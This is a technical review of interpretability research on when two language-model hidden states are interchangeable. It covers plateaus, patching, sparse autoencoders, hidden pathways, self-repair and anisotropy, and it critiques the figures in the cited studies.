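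The mixture is A when α is 0 and B when α is 1. For 50 evenly spaced values of α, the experiment measured how far the state after the last layer had moved, as a share of its movement at α = 1. If the effect grew steadily, a plot of this share against α would be a straight line with a slope of 1. A stable region with a sharp boundary would instead give a flat start, a jump and a flat end.

The flat–jump–flat shape appeared for pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". Pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines in the smallest Qwen2 model. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar ones probably share a region.

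The shape of the curve alone does not show whether the "mist" and "dust" states are interchangeable. Each curve runs from 0 to 1 by construction, so it does not show how much the output changed in total. A straight line could reflect either a tiny change throughout, as expected inside a shared region, or a large change that accumulates evenly. Telling these apart would require the absolute size of the change.

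Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books to see how general the boundaries were. They measured sharpness by the steepest slope of each curve. In both model families, the median slope increased with model size. It also increased with training. Randomly initialised OLMo models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump sharpened as the models processed more text. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one.

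They also took two-dimensional slices through the space of states and coloured each point by its output. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training went on, areas of nearly solid colour appeared, their borders sharpened, and some areas seemed to split.

The regions were large. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path between dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of feed-forward gates changed sign. Most of these sign changes therefore had little visible effect on the final state. When the researchers mixed states after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

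Plateaus explain why equal distances can have very different effects. If the boundary lies halfway between A and B, moving from 0 to 40 per cent of the way may change the model's output little, while moving from 45 to 55 per cent changes it a great deal. But these mixtures of A and B are artificial states. The plateau around A shows that the output stays nearly the same when A is displaced within it, and the jump shows that replacing A with B changes the output.

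### Later tests on larger models

Two studies from 2026 made similar measurements on one model with 1.7 billion parameters and others with 7 to 9 billion. Both kept the length of the state fixed, so normalisation could not explain the result. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found plateaus in six models from different families, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results, but they used different methods and don't identify which Gemma model they tested, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

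Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated an early state towards a chosen direction until the state in the second-to-last layer had moved by a set amount. They report that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive when they measured the effect on the predictions by KL divergence. Moving a state the same distance can therefore have little effect in one direction and a large effect in another.

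They also compared directions that correspond to a concept with mixtures of two such directions. They found the direction for gender, for example, by averaging the differences between the states for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". The model was more sensitive to these directions than to their mixtures. They modelled the response by raising the push along each direction to a power p and adding the results. With p = 2, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. The average p for concept directions was 2.42, which means the mixture leaves the plateau about 6 per cent further out. For random directions, the average was 2.03.

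The preference for concept directions is consistent but modest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret it as a sign of error correction, in which later layers suppress noise while preserving meaningful features. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead come from a general robustness learned in training, or from the model pushing unusual states back towards those that real text produces. The size and shape of a plateau matter more than its cause for predicting whether a swap will change the output.

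In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved a state around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how fast the output of a group of layers changed. They found that each state from real text is surrounded by a slow zone, or basin, where the layers draw nearby states closer together.

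A circle through two randomly chosen real states usually passed through two basins with a fast zone between them. Pairs of artificial states with the same mean and covariance as the real ones generally shared one basin. Barrier height alone separated real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These measurements mostly concern later states, but in one experiment Finlayson and colleagues also recorded predictions. When they rotated a Llama state along a direction from English to Chinese, the most likely next token was typically English throughout one basin and Chinese throughout the other. To isolate the state's own effect, they had removed the rest of the prompt except the marker that begins a text. In a normal prompt, attention could add information from other positions. Preserving the top token, or only its language, is also a much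 looser standard than preserving the whole distribution over next tokens.

The barriers limit what plateaus can explain, because a state can move some way within its basin with little effect, but two unrelated real states usually lie in different basins. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar states, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, to behave in a more complicated way. The two states at "bank" are an example, so results for random pairs may not apply to them.

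### Reconstructions that preserve the output

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It is ordinarily trained to keep the approximation close to the original state, but the end-to-end version is trained to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared the two in GPT-2 Small. They also trained a combined version that keeps both the predictions and the states in later layers close to the originals. The table shows three autoencoders for the state entering layer 6, counting from 0. The last column gives the rise in cross-entropy loss from 3.139, its value without an autoencoder. This loss measures how poorly a model predicts the actual next token.

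| What training keeps close | Dictionary vectors per token | Length of rewritten state relative to original | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state itself (ordinary) | 69.4 | 0.92 | 0.145 |
| The predictions (end-to-end) | 27.5 | 0.31 | 0.144 |
| The predictions and later states | 36.8 | 0.56 | 0.125 |

The lengths exclude the first position, where GPT-2's states are unusually long. A vector with 31 per cent of the original's length must be at least 69 per cent of that length away from it, whatever its direction. On average, the end-to-end version was therefore much further from the original than the ordinary version's length required it to be, yet it did no more damage to the predictions. At layer 10, the end-to-end version's output had 15 per cent of the original length. Braun and colleagues attribute the model's tolerance of this shrinkage to layer normalisation.

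Length explained only part of the difference, because both versions trained on predictions also reproduced the original direction less accurately. Normalising the states before comparing them greatly improved the match but left the ranking of the three methods largely unchanged.

A large difference between states can have little effect on the output in two ways. With the end-to-end autoencoder, the states remained far from the originals in every later layer, so the model reached similar predictions by a different route. With the combined version, most of the difference faded by the late layers, where the states were about as close to the originals as with the ordinary autoencoder. Retraining the end-to-end version from another random start produced quite different dictionary vectors but a similar output distribution, which suggests that many routes lead to similar predictions.

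All of these replacements had some effect. A rise of 0.145 is nearly 5 per cent of the original loss and would fail a test with a small tolerance. The comparison shows that distance can increase greatly without adding to the damage. It does not show how often two real states have this relationship, because it uses vectors that training selected for their effect on the output.

In one experiment in the same paper, Braun and colleagues swapped in values from real text. They found the direction along which states before layer 10 varied most. At every position except the first, they replaced the component in that direction with its value at a position in another text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions. But the excluded first position accounts for the most extreme values in this direction, so the swaps covered much less distance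 than the direction's total variance suggests.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) later weakened the case for end-to-end training. It reports that briefly fine-tuning an ordinary sparse autoencoder on KL divergence improves its cross-entropy loss. Other fine-tuning methods gave similar improvements, but combining them did not add their gains together. Karvonen takes this as a sign that ordinary autoencoders share an error that is easy to correct. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.

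### Clear structure with little effect

Distances between states can also follow a clear pattern that has little influence on the model's answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied how six models represent numbers on either side of a change in digit count. The distance between the states for 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. In all the main layers, numerical distance plus an extra gap between 9 and 10 matched the measured distances better than numerical distance alone.

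To test whether this gap mattered, Cacioli trained a simple classifier to separate one-digit from two-digit numbers using the states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which gave a direction for digit count. Cacioli then added a vector in that direction to the states while the model answered questions about which of two numbers was larger, and measured the change in the model's confidence. Confidence was the difference between the logits of the two answers, which averaged about 8 without intervention. As a control, Cacioli added vectors of the same length in ten random directions.

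| Layer | Change along digit-count direction | Change along random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The table gives the size of each change. Confidence rose at layer 5 and fell at layer 8. The effect was small from layer 16 onwards, where the geometric pattern was clearest. Cacioli reports that the effect shrank about 60-fold from layer 5 to layer 16, but the published figures show a drop of about 35-fold. Only the drop from layer 5 to layer 27 is close to 60-fold.

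Even the smaller figure may overstate how much less the model used the pattern. The length of the added vector depended on the classifier's weights, so it could differ between layers. A classifier can separate two groups of states with small weights if they lie far apart, so the added vector would be shortest where the groups were farthest apart. The effect of random directions also fell, from 0.009 to 0.001, which is consistent with this. Relative to these controls, the effect of the digit-count direction was about 50 to 85 per cent smaller at layers 16, 23 and 27 than at layer 5, but still at least ten times that of a random direction.

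The experiment added a vector rather than swapping whole states, and it covered only one model. It supports the claim that a prominent geometric pattern can have little effect on an answer, but it does not show that the states for 9 and 10 are interchangeable in the later layers.

*HeadEdit* (2026) reports a similar gap in the final state of Qwen3-4B. Simple classifiers could predict aspects of the model's behaviour from randomly chosen subspaces of that state, and larger subspaces gave better predictions. But editing the state along the same subspaces changed almost nothing about the model's behaviour. A classifier can use any direction that carries information, while the effect of that direction on the model's prediction depends on how the unembedding matrix weights it.

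## When an unchanged output does not show equivalence

Two states that pass the swap test in both directions are interchangeable by definition. Researchers usually want to conclude something stronger, namely that the model uses the two states in the same way. The argument runs as follows:

1. The output did not change.
2. The inserted state is one that the model could be in on ordinary input.
3. The contexts tested are representative.
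4. So the two states play the same role.

Any of the three premises can be false. Even if all three are true, the conclusion may not follow, because other parts of the model can compensate for a difference between the states.

### Real vectors in unusual places

A whole-state swap inserts a vector that the model produced, but may put it in a context where it never occurs. For example, when the "bank" state from "The local bank" replaces the one in "The steep bank", later layers process a financial "bank" directly after "steep". *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an inserted value may be incompatible with the recipient's context. An unchanged output may then mean only that later layers could not use the new state in that context.

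A partial swap, which replaces only some coordinates, can create a vector that no input produces. Suppose all of a model's natural states lie on a circle of radius r around the origin, and a researcher copies the first coordinate of the source (r, 0) into the recipient (0, r). The result, (r, r), is r√2 from the origin, about 41 per cent farther than any natural state. Grant and colleagues prove that partial swaps are guaranteed to stay among the natural states only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values also occurs naturally. Coordinates that rise and fall together do not meet this condition.

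Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move states in Llama-based models. The methods were reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder; mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two groups of states; and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the state and swaps some of the rotated coordinates. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. All three methods left states further from natural states than the baseline, which compared natural states with each other. None of the three copies a whole state unchanged from another run, so the result provides little evidence about whole-state swaps.

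The choice of source matters too. Zhang and Nanda found signs that adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings pushes the model's internal states off distribution. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" in the prompt avoids this problem because the model runs on ordinary text.

### The same score from a different unit

An unnatural state can give exactly the right output by a route that the model never normally takes. Grant and colleagues show this in a small circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units:

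unit 1 = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The circuit sums the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is above zero and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
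|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times. Now suppose a researcher replaces the natural A state (0, 1, 1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total stays at 0.5, but it now comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state of either class. Unit 3 is an example of a hidden pathway, Grant and colleagues' term for a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention.

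The other shifted state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), produces the same value in every unit as the natural state (1, 0, 1, 0), so here the unchanged total does reflect the same computation. But both shifted states are about 0.87 from the nearest natural state, so this distance cannot show which match is misleading.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the shifted states onto the region between the two natural A states. The projected state no longer counts as A, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original success. But both shifted states project onto the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), with a total of 0, so the projection removes the success that used an ordinary unit as well as the one that used the silent unit. The circuit doesn't assign this point to A even though it is the average of the two natural A states.

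### Differences that appear only in some contexts

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number v that stands for the context. The highest of three scores wins, with ties going to the earlier letter:

score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + v − 1

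With the shifted state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5, so the circuit answers A when v is at most 0.75 and C when v is higher. With the natural state (0, 1, 1, 0), the circuit answers A until v exceeds 1.5. A researcher who tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would always see the same answer from both states, but at v = 0.9 the circuit answers C with the shifted state and A with the natural one.

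Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and place it in the behavioural null-space for the tested contexts but not for a wider set. They give a range of 0.75 to 1 for v, but with their weights neither natural A state leads to C until v exceeds 1.25.

Nobody can test every context, so a patching score is an average over a population of intervention tests, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes it.

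*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". One attention head that helps detect the repeated name ranked second in importance among the model's 144 heads when the source prompts contained three different names. When the source prompts only exchanged the two names, the head dropped out of the top 26. In that case both prompts repeat a name, so the head has no difference to detect, and swapping its output is barely a test of what the head does.

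### Changes that the measure barely registers

The first premise can fail unnoticed, because "the output did not change" means that a chosen score changed little. In the extended circuit with v = 0, the natural state (0, 1, 1, 0) gives A a lead of 0.25 over B, while the shifted state gives a tie. A researcher who recorded only the winning class would miss this difference.

Probabilities have a similar weakness when they are close to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9999 and a swap lowers its logit by 3. The odds against "Paris" rise 20-fold, but its probability falls only to 0.998.

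The KL divergence for this change is also small, about 0.002 nats in one order and 0.004 in the other, well within the earlier tolerance of 0.05. The logit difference would show the full drop of 3. A test for equivalence therefore needs some prompts on which the model is unsure, and a check of the individual logits as well as the KL divergence.

### Components that offset the swap

The argument can also fail when all three premises hold. A swap may change what one component does, and later components may then compensate and largely restore the output. The "John and Mary" circuit, for example, has attention heads called name movers that copy the right name. When researchers ablated the name movers, which means they removed the heads' normal output, backup heads did more of the copying.

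*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines individual heads across the whole pretraining distribution and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in the Hydra study offset about 70 per cent of the original effect, leaving about 30 per cent visible.

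Partial compensation can still turn a failed equivalence test into a pass. If a swap would have changed the logits slightly and later components undo 70 per cent of that change, about 9 per cent of the original KL divergence remains, because KL divergence scales roughly with the square of a small logit change.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts to measure how much the swap's direction matters for one of the name-mover heads. Copying the head's output from an ordinary run into a run on a prompt with three different names raised the logit difference favouring the right name by 2.575. The reverse swap, into the ordinary run, lowered it by only 0.294. Someone who made only the reverse swap would rank this head twelfth, although it has the largest effect of any head in the other direction.

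They call the gap between the two effects, here −2.281, the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. They also prove a limit on its size:

|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the component‖ × ‖change in everything that bypasses it‖ × (largest curvature)

The changes come from switching from one prompt to the other. The curvature describes how far the later computation departs from simple addition, so the interaction would be zero if the later layers only added the two contributions. Closely matched prompts also keep the interaction small, but they may leave out the difference that a component responds to, as the name-exchange example shows.

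Removing the name movers raised the effect of one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switched from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect with or without the name movers, so these three contribute in parallel all the time rather than only when the name movers fail.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works without any such waiting. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed this signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured the contribution of other units further on:

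contribution = baseline + γλ

For 68 of 81 units, the contribution followed a straight line with a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the values in between fairly well. A unit that switched on only when the main signal was badly weakened would instead give a flat line and then a rise. For 52 of these 68 units, γ was negative. They oppose the main neurons even in a run without intervention, and weakening the main signal weakens their opposition.

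If Ahmad and colleagues are right, compensation can't be ignored even for small changes. A swap that slightly changes the main signal also slightly changes the opposing signal, so part of the swap's effect cancels even when the two states are close. The evidence comes from one task, measured at one token, and from units the researchers selected because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. Seven of ten heads in the "John and Mary" circuit followed the same rule, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* covered a far wider range of text and found no such pattern.

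Path patching can expose some of this cancellation by letting the swapped value reach only one chosen later component at a time. The evidence that two states share a role is much stronger if they have the same effect along each path than if large effects along several paths cancel.

### Reducing and reporting divergence

One reply to these problems is that divergence is harmless for many claims. A researcher who claims only that a state is sufficient to produce a certain answer need not worry if the model reaches it in an unusual way, and one interested only in outputs can ignore a difference that later layers discard. Grant and colleagues accept this, but add that no single list of harmless divergences works for every claim, because which divergences are harmless depends on the claim. The claim that two states play the same role is among the more vulnerable to divergence, since it concerns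 how the model reaches the answer as well as the answer itself.

Researchers can also train the intervention to stay closer to natural states. Grant and colleagues adapted a method called the counterfactual latent loss for use with DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the properties the swapped state should have. Training then rewards the intervention for landing near that average:

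loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the state after the swap and h* is the average. The adapted version applies the loss only to the coordinates that matter for the answer.

In a small network that sorts artificial data into ten classes, the earth mover's distance along those coordinates was 0.032 with ordinary DAS training and 0.007 with the new loss. The new loss did not lower IIA, which was 0.9988, compared with 0.997 for ordinary training. The original version of the loss also reduced divergence in a Llama-based model without lowering IIA, as long as its weight in training was small.

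Across 30 training runs on the artificial data, lower divergence correlated with higher IIA on classes outside the training set, and accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation. However, the loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. The loss also cannot help with a plain whole-state swap, because that involves no training.

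For any kind of swap, Grant and colleagues recommend testing more contexts and reporting how far the intervention moved the states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this for Gemma 3. After steering, patching and adding noise, the altered states had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original lengths. Between natural states at the same positions, the middle 90 per cent of length ratios ran from 0.90 to 1.11, so the lengths look ordinary. The cosines are less reassuring than the paper suggests, because their natural range began at 0.997 and a value just above 0.99 would fall below it.

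The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates the judgement. It flags a patched state whose Mahalanobis distance, which is scaled by the natural spread in each direction, exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence harmful if the patch has at least a tenth of the effect of changing the full input, and harmless otherwise. This rule would miss a dormant change, which by definition has little effect in the contexts tested. The distance threshold also looks too low for large vectors. If 768 coordinates follow a normal distribution, a typical natural state has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28, so the library would flag nearly every state unless it rescales the score.

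### The search for a test of harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled method for telling which divergences are harmful for a given claim. Their approximate procedure isolates the unnatural part of a state, adds it to many natural states and checks whether the output changes. They warn that it can fail, especially with dormant changes.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this procedure and several others by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt and could activate only under an intervention. Liu and Chen then turned them off to see exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

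Distance from the natural states performed badly at picking out the successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is again chance. Those successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway can let a small change to the state switch the decision, whereas a genuine success often takes a larger change. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks, and the procedure from Grant and colleagues scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

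Their own test reruns the model while holding each feed-forward unit downstream of the intervention within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A refined version, which also compares combinations of units with those in similar natural runs, recovered much of the loss in some models, but it scored 0.48 on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing.

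Liu and Chen also ran the test on the four models without any planted pathways. Units outside their normal range never contributed more than a typical decision margin to a successful whole-state patch. This is encouraging for whole-state swaps, but these patches were meant to change the answer, and swaps that leave it unchanged might behave differently. The result also covers only pathways that involve out-of-range units. With the same threshold, the test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that relied on planted pathways of this kind, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which every unit stayed within its range.

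## Representations close together that cannot be swapped

Two states can also lie close together but lead to different predictions. In the toy model, the states (1, 0) and (1, 0.05) had a cosine similarity of 0.999, but replacing the first with the second raised the probability of "of" from 0.50 to 0.99, because later layers multiply the second coordinate by 100.

The same thing can happen in the last step of a real model. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, GPT-2 Small's final normalisation gives every state a length of √768, or about 27.7. Two such states with a cosine of 0.99 are 27.7 × √(2 × 0.01), or about 3.9, apart. Replacing state a with state b changes the gap between the logits of two tokens by

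change = (w₁ − w₂) · (b − a)

where w₁ and w₂ are the tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Suppose w₁ − w₂ has length 1. If b − a points the same way, the change is 3.9, which multiplies the odds between the two tokens by about 50. If b − a points in a random direction, the change is typically about 0.14, which shifts the odds by about 15 per cent. A cosine of 0.99 is therefore compatible with a small effect or a very large one. In earlier layers, a short distance can also have a large effect if the two states lie on either side of a boundary between stable regions.

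### A few dimensions that dominate the cosine

In transformers, the states of even unrelated tokens often have a high cosine similarity. Researchers call this property anisotropy and measure it as the average cosine similarity between the states of random token pairs at a given layer. An average near 1 means that the states lie in a narrow cone.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to individual dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension:

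cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Averaging each dimension's term in the cosine over many pairs shows how much that dimension contributes to the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four models with 768 dimensions each. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.885. One dimension contributed 76 per cent of that, and the top three together contributed 97 per cent. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.981, nearly all of it from a single dimension. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, averaged only 0.13 and 0.10.

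One dimension of XLNet's last layer has an average value of 180. The others average about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two states both have a value of exactly 180 in that dimension and their other 767 entries are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.986. Even if all 767 entries had the opposite sign in the second state, the cosine would still be 0.97.

A dimension with a large, constant value raises every cosine but has little effect on which pairs rank as most similar, while one whose value varies a lot can determine the ranking. To tell which case applied, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions and recomputed the cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines without the top three dimensions explained only 23 per cent of the variance in the original cosines. In XLNet's last layer, the cosines without one dominant dimension explained 3 per cent. The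 researchers reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

Some of the very high cosines occur at particular token positions. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens at the start of a text was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Later work links a similar pattern to massive activations, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes as a few entries hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at one token position and largely the same on every input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a token in Qwen3-4B has a massive activation, its state points in nearly the same direction whatever the input. A high cosine between two such states is therefore weak evidence that they carry the same information about their texts.

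### Whether the model uses the dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested how much each dimension affects the model's predictions. They set one dimension at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominate the cosine had only a tiny effect. The mismatch between a dimension's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Zeroing a dominant dimension still often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but the effect was far smaller than its share of the cosine would suggest.

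Later work found that some models depend heavily on a few dimensions with extreme values. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in its last layer, meaning dimensions whose value is among the most extreme 1 per cent for at least half of all inputs. The table shows how often five of the models predicted the next token correctly before and after the researchers set all these dimensions to zero.

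| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions make frequent tokens such as "the" more likely to be predicted. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions added about as much to the logits of these tokens as the other 5,084 dimensions combined.

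The two studies are not directly comparable. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one dimension at a time in small models and measured KL divergence, while Macocco and colleagues zeroed dozens together and measured accuracy. Timkey and van Schijndel also chose dimensions by their share of the cosine, whereas Macocco and colleagues chose those with extreme values. Still, the later results show that a dimension with extreme values can strongly affect a model's predictions.

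Neither study swapped states, and zeroing a dimension can have a very different effect from swapping it. If an entry is 180 in one state and 181 in another, setting it to zero may do serious damage, while a swap changes it by only 1. An entry like this can be essential to the model and still make unrelated states look alike. The effect of a swap depends on how much the entry differs between the two states and how strongly later layers respond to that difference.

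*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) supports the idea that a few directions distort the cosine. It studies text encoders, which turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search. In the nine encoders with the most crowded spaces, removing the ten most dominant directions raised the average rank correlation used to judge the cosine from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions did not have this effect. The paper does not claim that this proves the cause, because the removed directions may also carry useful information.

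### Ambiguous words in three models

Scott and colleagues argue that ambiguous words show such a mismatch. They report that in late layers, the two states of a word move closer together while the model's predictions move further apart. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B.

The experiment started with 190 sentence pairs for homonyms such as "bank" and 97 for words that have gained a newer sense, such as "mouse" for a computer device. One version of the sentences was for measuring distances, and another, with the ambiguous word at a matching position, was for swaps. The table shows how many pairs passed the checks.

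| Pairs used | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms, for distances | 167 | 166 | 156 |
| Homonyms, for swaps | 66 | 74 | 86 |
| Newer senses, for distances | 93 | 94 | 86 |
| Newer senses, for swaps | 25 | 32 | 36 |

The researchers divided each model's layers into early, middle and late groups after looking at their first results. The late group covers the last 3 layers of GPT-2, the last 11 of Llama and the last 15 of Qwen. The next table gives the cosine distance between the two states of a homonym, as a mean for GPT-2 and a median for the other models. Words with newer senses followed the same pattern as homonyms.

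| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Scott and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the predictions differ most where the states are closest. Distances in the late layers are smaller than in the middle layers, but not smaller than in the early layers. In GPT-2, the late distance is 2.4 times the early one. In Qwen, the distance rises again to 0.50 in the final layer.

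Even the drop in distance between a homonym's two senses from the middle to the late layers disappears when we divide by the paper's own baseline for Llama, the distance between the states of a word that keeps its meaning but changes position. This baseline was 0.113 in the early layers, 0.223 in the middle and 0.190 in the late ones, so the homonym distance was about 4.3, 2.4 and 2.5 times the baseline.

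Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for anisotropy but argue that this does not affect their conclusions, partly because earlier work found that anisotropy in left-to-right models peaks in the middle layers, where they measured the largest distances. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's last two layers were its most anisotropic. The average distance between random tokens was 0.36 in the second-to-last layer and 0.115 in the last. The late distance of 0.167 for homonyms could therefore be below or above the average for random tokens, depending on the layer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and may have recorded the states at different points.

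### Predictions read from intermediate layers

Scott and colleagues also claim that the predictions for the two senses move apart. To measure this, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a state from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix as if no layers remained. In GPT-2, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions averaged 2.08 nats in the early layers, 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. It also rose from early to middle to late layers in Llama and Qwen.

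These values are very large, and the tiny constant that prevents infinite results limits the KL divergence to about 23 nats. The paper's description of the calculation does not mention the final normalisation that a model applies before the unembedding matrix. If Scott and colleagues left it out, a state with a larger norm would produce more extreme logits and a larger divergence.

Suppose two states give a pair of tokens logits of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The KL divergence is 0.46 nats. Making both states ten times longer changes the logits to (10, 0) and (0, 10) and raises the divergence to 10 nats, but leaves the cosine between the states unchanged. States usually grow longer as a model adds the output of each block, so the divergence could increase with depth even if the angle between the states stayed the same.

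Scott and colleagues also calculated the cosine distance between the logits, which ignores their length, and the results fit this explanation. In Llama, the distance rose from 0.51 to 0.65 and then fell to 0.55, and in Qwen it fell from 0.71 in the middle layers to 0.61 in the late ones. It kept rising only in GPT-2. The evidence that the predictions move steadily apart in all three models therefore depends on a measure that may partly reflect the length of the states.

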